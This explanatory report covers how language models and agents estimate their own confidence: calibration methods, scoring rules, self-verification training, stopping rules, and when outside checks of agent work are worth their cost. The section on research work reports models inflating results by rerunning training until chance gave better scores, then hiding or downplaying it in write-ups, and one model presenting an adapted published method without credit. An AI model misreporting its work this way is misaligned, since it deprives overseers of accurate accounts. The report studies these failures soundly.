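Ten answers that all name Paris give an entropy of 0. If six name Paris and four name Lyon, the entropy is about 0.67, a sign of doubt. But a model that makes the same mistake ten times also has an entropy of 0. The method multiplies the compute needed for each answer. It also suits short answers better than software patches, because two working patches can look quite different.

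### When asking the model is worth the extra call

Whether P(True) adds anything to the likelihood depends on the task and the model. Phalod compared them in five small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters each, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

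| | ARC, likelihood per token | ARC, P(True) | ARC, total likelihood | TruthfulQA, likelihood per token | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, total likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
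| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Asking Qwen2.5-7B whether its answer was correct raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on the science questions, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's P(True) on TruthfulQA was worse than chance, so it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. A model that has absorbed a misconception will probably repeat it when asked to check. That could explain the weaker results on TruthfulQA, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to establish it as the cause.

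The total likelihood, which needs no second call, beat P(True) for all five models on TruthfulQA. The comparison is slightly uneven because the total sometimes selects a different answer, so its AUROC covers a different set of mistakes. The practical difference is still large. If a developer lets Qwen2.5-7B answer only the questions it is most confident about and tolerates errors on 10% of those, the model could answer 46% of ARC questions using P(True) and 33% using the total likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 0.3% using P(True) and 12% using the total likelihood.

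Rephrasing the check as an audit also raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. In some settings, P(True) ranked answers better than the likelihood per token but was worse calibrated, so a developer who wants to use P(True) as a probability may still have to correct it.

The DeepSeek result is weak evidence against reasoning models, because Phalod's procedure scores each option without letting the model reason first. Under those conditions, DeepSeek answered only 27.8% of the four-option ARC questions correctly, which is close to chance, so it had little knowledge to draw on when judging its answers.

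### Rescaling the numbers afterwards

If a model's confidence is consistently too high, the simplest repair leaves the model alone and changes the number. Platt scaling converts the stated probability $p$ to log-odds, stretches and shifts them, and converts back:

$$q = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the new probabilities fit a set of attempts with known outcomes. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with one parameter, $T$, which divides the model's scores for the possible answers. Developers usually choose the $T$ that maximises the probability that the rescaled scores assign to the correct labels (*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, 2022). For a single yes/no probability, temperature scaling is the formula above with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

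In the hundred-task example, the model's stated confidence was 90% for attempts that succeeded 36% of the time and 20% for attempts that succeeded 12.5% of the time. Platt scaling with $a = 0.38$ and $b = -1.42$ corrects both figures. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, so it can lower the 90% but not to 50% or below. It therefore cannot fully correct an agent whose confidence is above 50% on tasks it usually fails.

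Neither method adds information. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the attempts and the AUROC stay the same. (With three or more answer options, temperature scaling can slightly reorder confidence across questions, but it never changes which option the model prefers.)

Within a familiar task, a model's confidence can be matched well to its success rate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which predates large language models, compared calibration methods and found that temperature scaling was the simplest and often the most effective. Kadavath and colleagues found that chat models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but that a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several benchmarks.

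The correction can fail when task difficulty changes. Suppose the agent in the example moves to easier tasks, where 80% of attempts succeed, but its recall and false positive rate stay the same. About 84% of its declared successes are now real, but its rescaled confidence is still 36%, which is 48 points too low on average. A correction that helps on bug fixes may therefore make estimates less accurate on database migrations, so a developer has to fit $a$ and $b$ again on results from the new work.

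### Why the Brier score favours honest probabilities

Training can change the ranking as well as the level, but it needs a reward that a model cannot increase by misstating its confidence. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and the Brier score is one of them. Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

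The last term does not depend on what the model states, and the squared term is smallest when $q = p$. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.57, and stating 0% gives 0.30.

Not every sensible-looking penalty works this way. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome, its expected value would be

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p)$$

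For any $p$ below 50%, this is smallest at $q = 0$. A model with a 30% chance of success would do best by claiming it is certain to fail, and one with a 70% chance by claiming it is certain to succeed.

A proper scoring rule can still reward wrong answers when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. If the model states its true probability $p$ of being correct, the expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the answer is certain to be right and also when it is certain to be wrong. A model trained on the Brier score alone could therefore get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

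### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a point for a correct answer. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

and its expected value is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model maximises its expected reward by honestly reporting its probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and deliberate nonsense earns nothing.

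The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If the combined reward uses it, a model that states 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works with any proper rule whose penalties are bounded, given a suitable weight on correctness.

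They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so that low confidence would often be justified. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other benchmarks covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | New tasks, accuracy | New tasks, AUROC | New tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
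| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| The same, using answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated close to 100% confidence on every task. Its AUROC is at chance, and its calibration error equals its error rate on both sets of tasks, as would happen if it always stated full confidence. Its reward was the same for a lucky guess as for a sure answer, so training gave it no incentive to state lower confidence when it was unsure.

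The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but reduced accuracy by about one point. On new tasks the error was 0.21, half of what it was before training but still large. The model's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones almost as well on new tasks (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69). A developer who moved this model to a new task could therefore probably correct much of the remaining error by rescaling its confidence with a modest number of labelled examples. The AUROC of a second model, trained on mathematics, fell further, from 0.67 to 0.60 on other tasks, and its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

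Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from writing about uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis, which made its answers less than half as long. On unfamiliar tasks, though, its confidence in answers that contradicted each other could still add up to more than 100%.

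Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 when they trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly, before proposing any answer. A model trained on trivia could partly tell which mathematics and coding questions it would get right, but its probabilities for them were poorly calibrated.

### Confidence at every step of a long task

An agent's individual steps rarely have a single right answer, and only the final result shows whether the task was done. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara therefore has the agent estimate its chance of eventual success at every step and uses the Brier score to compare each estimate with the outcome of the whole run. The training method already makes six attempts at each task, so the outcome labels require no extra runs.

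The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. Four variants of the reward reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without changing the agent's success rate. Rewarding only the correct format had no such effect.

Hathidara notes that much of that fall in ECE comes from the agent learning the base rate, which is the share of steps that belong to a successful run. That share was 5.7%, because the agent completed only 20% of its tasks and failed runs were about four times as long as successful ones. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the base rate. An agent that reported 6% confidence at every step would have had an ECE near zero without distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

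The evidence of better discrimination comes from the first three steps, where a step's position in the run doesn't help predict the outcome. AUROC for these steps rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. Among the 10% of them with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to 56–66%. Even the confidence stated with the first action, before any feedback, became informative, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70.

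Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to find out what the agent had learned. Training made no detectable difference on these comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. Only 15 to 20 tasks per version had both a success and a failure, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. But the agent clearly learned more about which tasks it tends to fail than about which attempts are going badly. The training method makes this likely, because when all six attempts at a task fail, every step in them gets the same label, and the agent learns to report low confidence on that task from the start.

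Such a signal is useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but it is of little use for choosing among several attempts at one task or noticing that a promising run has gone wrong.

In TextWorld, another text game, the agent did become better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, by 0.07 in AUROC over the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full run. Results in WebShop, a simulated online shop, were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. The paper describes TextWorld as a test of transfer, but Hathidara retrained the agent there, so the result shows that the method works in a second environment, not that an agent trained on household chores can judge its chances at other tasks.

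In experiments on recorded runs, training raised the confidence signal's AUROC to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop, while a formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Anyone testing a step-by-step confidence signal should therefore check that it does better than a step counter. Six scoring methods gave similar AUROCs in the same experiments, including the plain-distance penalty that rewards exaggeration. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so this similarity doesn't show that the penalty produces accurate probabilities.

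### Training a model to check its own work

The rewards above train a model to attach a confidence score to its answer. Another approach trains it to examine the answer and judge whether it is correct. The main question for this approach is where to get the correct judgments for training.

In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues used an answer key to train a model to judge its own solutions to mathematics problems. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer, and the model earned a reward for judging its solution correctly. The researchers discarded problems that the model always got wrong and gave it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge, so that it could not score well by always giving the same verdict.

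| Accuracy at judging another model's solutions | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge solutions helped all three models, although for the largest it was hardly better than training to solve problems. The solutions they judged came from a different model, so the skill was not limited to recognizing their own mistakes. Training to judge also made the models' own solutions shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model solved about as many problems after learning to judge as after learning to solve (38.4% against 38.9%), using about a quarter of the text.

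Using the verdicts to choose among answers improved results less. When the smallest model added its own verdicts to a majority vote, accuracy rose by 0 to 3.4 points on four benchmarks, and the largest gain probably came from one problem in a 30-problem competition. All the training and testing used mathematics, so it is unclear whether the skill extends to planning or software. A model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions may also learn to judge solutions as if half were right, which would bias its verdicts where successes are rare.

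Proofs cannot be graded against an answer key, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and trained a verifier to predict the scores. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while citing invented faults, and still receive the full reward. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's critiques, and the researchers used those scores to train a second model that checks whether the faults in a critique are real. With this check added to the reward, the average quality of the critiques, as measured by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same.

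The team also wanted the model that writes proofs to judge them honestly. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers had it write a proof followed by an assessment, and rewarded both:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its assessment. The full reward is zero if the output breaks the required format. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model claims a perfect score, and 0.24 if the model admits the failure in a well-argued assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model gains from admitting a failure but gains more from succeeding.

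As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and votes from the checking model determined whether each reported fault counted as real. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest score the verifier had given it. A proof got a 1 if no attempt found a real fault. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgements.

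With heavy computation at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's self-assessment. The fully solved problems passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and on the others the checks typically identified the real gaps. This is strong evidence that training can make self-evaluation useful without an answer key, at least on competition proofs. However, the training began with expert judgements of both proofs and critiques, so a team that wanted the same for legal drafting would need lawyers to judge drafts and critiques of them.

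In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tried to train a Qwen3 model without outside labels. The model answered unlabelled questions, checked each answer in three ways, and trained on the answers that passed every check five times. The 4-billion-parameter version improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on one mathematics competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another. Training on unfiltered answers to coding problems made it worse, so its verdicts must have carried some information about which answers were correct. Lee and Liang did use benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. They measured problem solving, not calibration, and they warn that the method could make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

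### An alarm with a limit on false alarms

A developer may mainly want a rule for stopping runs that are likely to fail, and calibrated scores alone don't provide one. Suppose a judge accurately gives 19,800 of 20,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 200 a 50% chance. Then 99 runs succeed in the large group and 100 in the small one. A rule that stops every run with less than a 1% chance would stop about half of the successful runs. Checking after every step makes this worse, because each additional check could stop a good run by mistake.

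Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn any series of step scores into an alarm with a limit on such mistakes. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded, so it reduces recall and is different from the false positive rate. The method needs recorded runs with their scores and final outcomes, and it works as follows:

1. Using half of the recorded runs, estimate how much more typical the scores so far are of failures than of successes. After step $t$, with scores $S_1, \dots, S_t$, this is the ratio

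$$M_t = \frac{p(S_1, \dots, S_t \mid \text{failure})}{p(S_1, \dots, S_t \mid \text{success})}$$

2. In the other half, take only the successful runs and note the highest value that $M_t$ reached in each.
3. Set the threshold high enough that few successful runs would ever cross it, with a margin for the limited size of the sample.
4. Stop a new run as soon as its ratio crosses the threshold.

Using each run's highest value accounts for the repeated checking. The developer chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the false alarm rate and a small probability $\delta$ to allow for the recorded runs being unrepresentative by chance. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the alarm stops at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs.

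The number of successful runs needed to set the threshold is at least

$$n \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With both set to 5%, 59 successful runs are needed. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would need about 200 labelled runs to produce that many, or about 400 if half are used to estimate the ratio.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that failures are caught. If the scores carry no information, the alarm still meets the limit but is useless. In tests on mathematics and question-answering tasks, the judges' average AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.70. On HotpotQA, with a very permissive false-alarm limit of 40%, the alarm stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the judge's raw score as the threshold caught 84% of failures but stopped 60% of successes.

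Stopping early sometimes saved little. On the MATH benchmark, it cut Claude Sonnet 4's token use by 16% but lowered its accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would save about as much and leave accuracy at 48%. In the best case Sadhuka and colleagues report, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens, a clearer gain.

A user who worries more about accepting failed work can swap the roles of success and failure in the same procedure, which then limits the share of failures that the rule accepts. The threshold would then depend on recorded failures, which are harder to collect for a stronger agent because it fails less often.

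The limit on false alarms holds only if new successful runs produce scores like those of the recorded ones. It still holds if only the success rate changes, because the threshold depends only on successful runs, whereas such a change can make a rescaled probability inaccurate. But a new model, a different tool or an unfamiliar kind of task can change the scores of successful runs. The limit also applies to the average across all successful runs, not to each kind of task. If most of the recorded successes were short bug fixes, the alarm could stop nearly every successful database migration and still stay within the overall limit.

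## When is the model's own verdict enough, and when is an outside check needed?

Even a well-calibrated probability does not settle whether to check a particular piece of work, because that also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an agent declares its work finished, and the work has a probability $q$ of being right. If it is wrong and someone uses it anyway, the loss is $L$. (This counts only the extra harm from using it, since someone has to redo wrong work in any case.) A perfect check costs $C$ and catches every error in time. The check is worth making when

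$$(1-q)L > C$$

or, equivalently, when $q < 1 - C/L$.

If an unchecked failure costs a team $L = 1{,}000$ and a check costs $C = 400$, skipping the check is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches on SWE-bench Pro an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% passed. A team that relied on the 73% estimate would skip the check, because the expected loss of 270 is less than 400. At the actual pass rate, the expected loss is 650, so skipping the check would cost the team an average of 250 more per patch than making it.

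The model's overconfidence matters here only because the threshold lies between the two figures. If the check cost 200, the team should run it whichever figure they used, and if it cost 700, they should skip it in both cases. Errors in the ground truth can also change the decision. In the extreme case described earlier, where faulty tests hid a true success rate of 65%, the expected loss would be 350, so skipping the check would be right after all.

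### Checks that make mistakes

As before, a check passes right work with probability $t$ and wrong work with probability $f$. Let $R$ be the cost of rejecting right work, such as the time spent redoing it. The check now prevents only a share $1-f$ of the losses and adds a new cost, so it is worth making when

$$(1-q)(1-f)L > C + q(1-t)R$$

Suppose the check in the example passes 90% of right work and 20% of wrong work, and $R$ is 300. At a success rate of 35%, it prevents an expected loss of 520 and costs about 410 in total, so its net benefit falls from 250 to about 110. If it passed more than 37% of wrong work, it would cost more than the loss it prevents.

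Self-evaluation that is far too weak to be the final verdict can still be a useful first filter if it costs almost nothing. The judge in the hundred-task example passed 90% of right work and 70% of wrong work. Only 41% of the work it passes is right, compared with 35% of all the work, so the expensive check is still needed. But the judge would reject about 23 of every 100 patches, nearly 20 of them faulty. The team would save about 9,200 on expensive checks and lose about 1,050 by redoing good patches.

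### Abstaining on the least certain cases

An agent can also abstain from judging the work it is least sure of and leave that work for a person to check. The next table shows what this costs for 100 patches, 35 of which are right. The agent passes the 40 patches it is most confident in without a check, and the other 60 get the perfect check at 400 each.

| | AUROC | Right patches among the 40 | Loss from errors | Cost of checks | Total |
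|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking | 0.85 | 30 | 10,000 | 24,000 | 34,000 |
| Weak ranking | 0.59 | 18 | 22,000 | 24,000 | 46,000 |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 14 | 26,000 | 24,000 | 50,000 |
| Check every patch | – | – | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Check no patches | – | – | 65,000 | 0 | 65,000 |

Abstaining costs less than checking every patch when the ranking is about as accurate as the final confidence of the web research agents described earlier. It costs more when the ranking is weak, close to GPT-5.2-Codex's ranking of its own patches, because only 45% of the patches that skip the check are then right, which is below the 60% threshold.

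If the ranking is random, abstention can never beat the cheaper of the two simple policies. When a share $a$ of the work skips the check, the average cost per patch is

$$a(1-q)L + (1-a)C$$

The cost of abstaining at random always lies between the cost of checking nothing and the cost of checking everything. For example, if 80% of the patches were right, checking none would cost 20,000, checking all would cost 40,000, and abstaining at random on 60 of them would cost 32,000.

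### Work that can be undone and work that cannot

Suppose an agent renames a function in a project under version control, and a mistake would be 20 times as bad as having to run the tests. The tests are worth running unless the agent is right more than 95% of the time, so its confidence hardly matters.

The model's own verdict is enough when a check would take more work than the mistake would cause, whatever the value of $q$, as with a first draft that the user is about to read and rewrite. But a mistake is easy to undo only if someone notices it before other work depends on it, so $L$ should include the extra work caused by finding it late.

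For irreversible actions, $L$ can be so large that no realistic level of confidence is enough. If wrongly deleting a customer's records costs 100,000 and a review costs 400, the agent should act alone only if it is right more than 99.6% of the time. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 750 comparable runs without a failure. The review also has to come before the deletion, because a check afterwards would find the mistake too late. Developers can instead reduce $L$, for instance by keeping a backup or delaying the deletion for a day.

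OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a similar division for the company's coding agent. If the user does not answer a question, the agent proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. This is a reasonable default, but the model still judges which decisions are consequential. Software that blocks a fixed list of actions until a person approves them does not depend on that judgement.

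### Tests that cover part of the goal

When tests cover only part of the goal, $q$ is the chance that work that passes them is fully correct. METR's study of patches that passed SWE-bench's tests suggests that maintainers would not merge roughly half of them. If each bad patch caused a loss of 1,000, the expected loss would be about 500 per patch, enough to justify a review that costs 400.

But many of those patches had only poor code quality, which usually costs less than broken code. It is more accurate to add up the losses from each kind of failure:

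$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i P(\text{failure } i)\, L_i$$

Suppose 10% of patches that pass the tests do not work, which costs 1,000 each, and another 40% are badly written, which costs 200 each. The expected loss per patch is 100 + 80 = 180, so a full review at 400 is not worthwhile. A reviewer who relied on the tests for the behaviour they cover, and read only for the rest, might charge 150, which would be worthwhile. Letting the agent retry until the tests pass would not replace this review, because more attempts do not make a passing patch more likely to be right.

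### Research and other work without a mechanical check

The rule is hardest to apply to work that no program can score, because $q$, $t$ and $f$ are then all uncertain. Even a careful evaluation may not supply $q$. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye graded models on their organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to people (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. This is the share of the rubric they completed, not the share of their work that was good enough to use. A month later, Hong tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

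Doing research involves some work that a program can score and some that it cannot. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can measure, from decisions about which numbers are worth improving. If a check covers only the tasks, someone still has to judge the decisions.

Even a measurable result can mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to invent a new way to train a language model that was already pre-trained. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

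Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models still reported inflated results, which they got by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. If the scores of identical runs are normally distributed, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method has no effect.

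The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye do not consider either write-up directly untrue, so checking each sentence for accuracy might not have exposed the problem.

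Some of these faults are easy to find. A reader with the logs can count the training runs, and someone can rerun the final method a fixed number of times and report the average. Judging novelty, however, takes knowledge of the field. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by adapting a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but did not mention where the method came from. The evaluation covers only one invention, and only two models attempted it without having seen the paper, so it shows that such misreporting happens but not how often.

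### When the agent's own reviewer says no

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. No program could score the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is working on unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

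They gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but abandoned promising ideas after small tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

The agents' self-evaluation was much better than their research. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their studies. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

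The subagent's rejection could have saved an expert days of work when deciding whether to read such a paper. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether the subagent recognises quality or rejects everything, because neither paper deserved acceptance. Estimating $t$ would require giving it good papers as well. The human verdicts are also limited, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. The study covers only two papers, so it gives little indication of how often agents would succeed at other research.

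Models can also fail in the opposite way. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify unsound research proposals, using expert judgements as labels. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, accepted every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. If 35% of all proposals were sound, 36% of those it accepted would be sound with the first prompt and 47% with the second, both below the 60% threshold in the earlier example.

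AI reviewers' verdicts need to be compared with human reviewers' verdicts before anyone relies on them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that AI reviewers rated an autonomous agent's papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop, but the paper did not calibrate those verdicts against human decisions.

### Choosing between research proposals

Proposals are harder to judge than papers in one respect, because they have no results to examine. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for judging proposals, built from pairs of AI safety proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Groups of four experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only judgements where the researcher reported strong confidence and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point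 scale.

This left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so Fable 5 was less than two standard errors above chance. The differences among models are also too uncertain to rank them.

The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so different people might have scored the two proposals being compared. Agreement was 83% on the 50 proposal pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Before discussion and filtering, agreement was 53%. The benchmark therefore covers the cases where experts agree most, and both people and models would probably do worse on ordinary proposals.

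Fable 5 did better on proposals written for different research questions, scoring 69% on 74 pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well each proposal answers the research question when both address the same one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

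Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at choosing between proposals, although both were among the top models on general agent benchmarks. With so few pairs, either model could be somewhat better than its score suggests, but a high score on other benchmarks is no reason to rely on its choice.

The labels also record what researchers preferred rather than which proposals would have worked. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead gave agents the literature of a research area up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with the papers the same community published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the community's general directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blinded reviews, experts rated the proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. Resemblance to published work is also an imperfect standard, because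 it could penalise a good idea that nobody had pursued. But the experts gave their lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of these were not overlooked opportunities.

Models seem to do better when the problem is fixed and a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite several evaluations in which agents outperformed human experts at such tasks, including optimising small language models. When the score is trustworthy, a team could reasonably let a model choose the next experiment while people choose the problem.

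### Human review as a verifier

Human reviewers also have values of $t$ and $f$, and these can be far from perfect. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of human patches that their projects had already accepted. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

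If every paper had one right verdict, and each committee independently got it wrong with probability $e$, the committees would disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. A disagreement rate of 25% would then imply an error rate of about 15%. The true rate could be higher, because mistakes that both committees make do not show up as disagreement.

Review also takes time, which runs short when agents produce more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level.

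| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. If the number of commented reviews per reviewer had stayed constant, the commented share would have fallen from 39% to about 19%, close to the 21% observed. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review.

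The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that many defects don't lead to a reversal, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. The study also covers only one company, chosen partly because it was unusually well placed to benefit from AI.

Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, although weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For the heavily automated contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%.

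When reviewers' time is limited, time spent on one change is time they can't spend on others. Suppose a team has ten hours to review 40 changes, eight of which are faulty. If the team picked ten changes at random and spent an hour on each, reviews that catch 80% of faults would find 1.6 faulty changes on average. Fifteen-minute reviews of all 40 would have to catch 20% of faults to do as well. If the agent's confidence ranked the changes well enough to put five of the eight faulty ones among the ten that get an hour, the longer reviews would find four on average. The data from He and colleagues cannot show which approach is better, because they did not measure how many faults either silent approvals or commented reviews caught.
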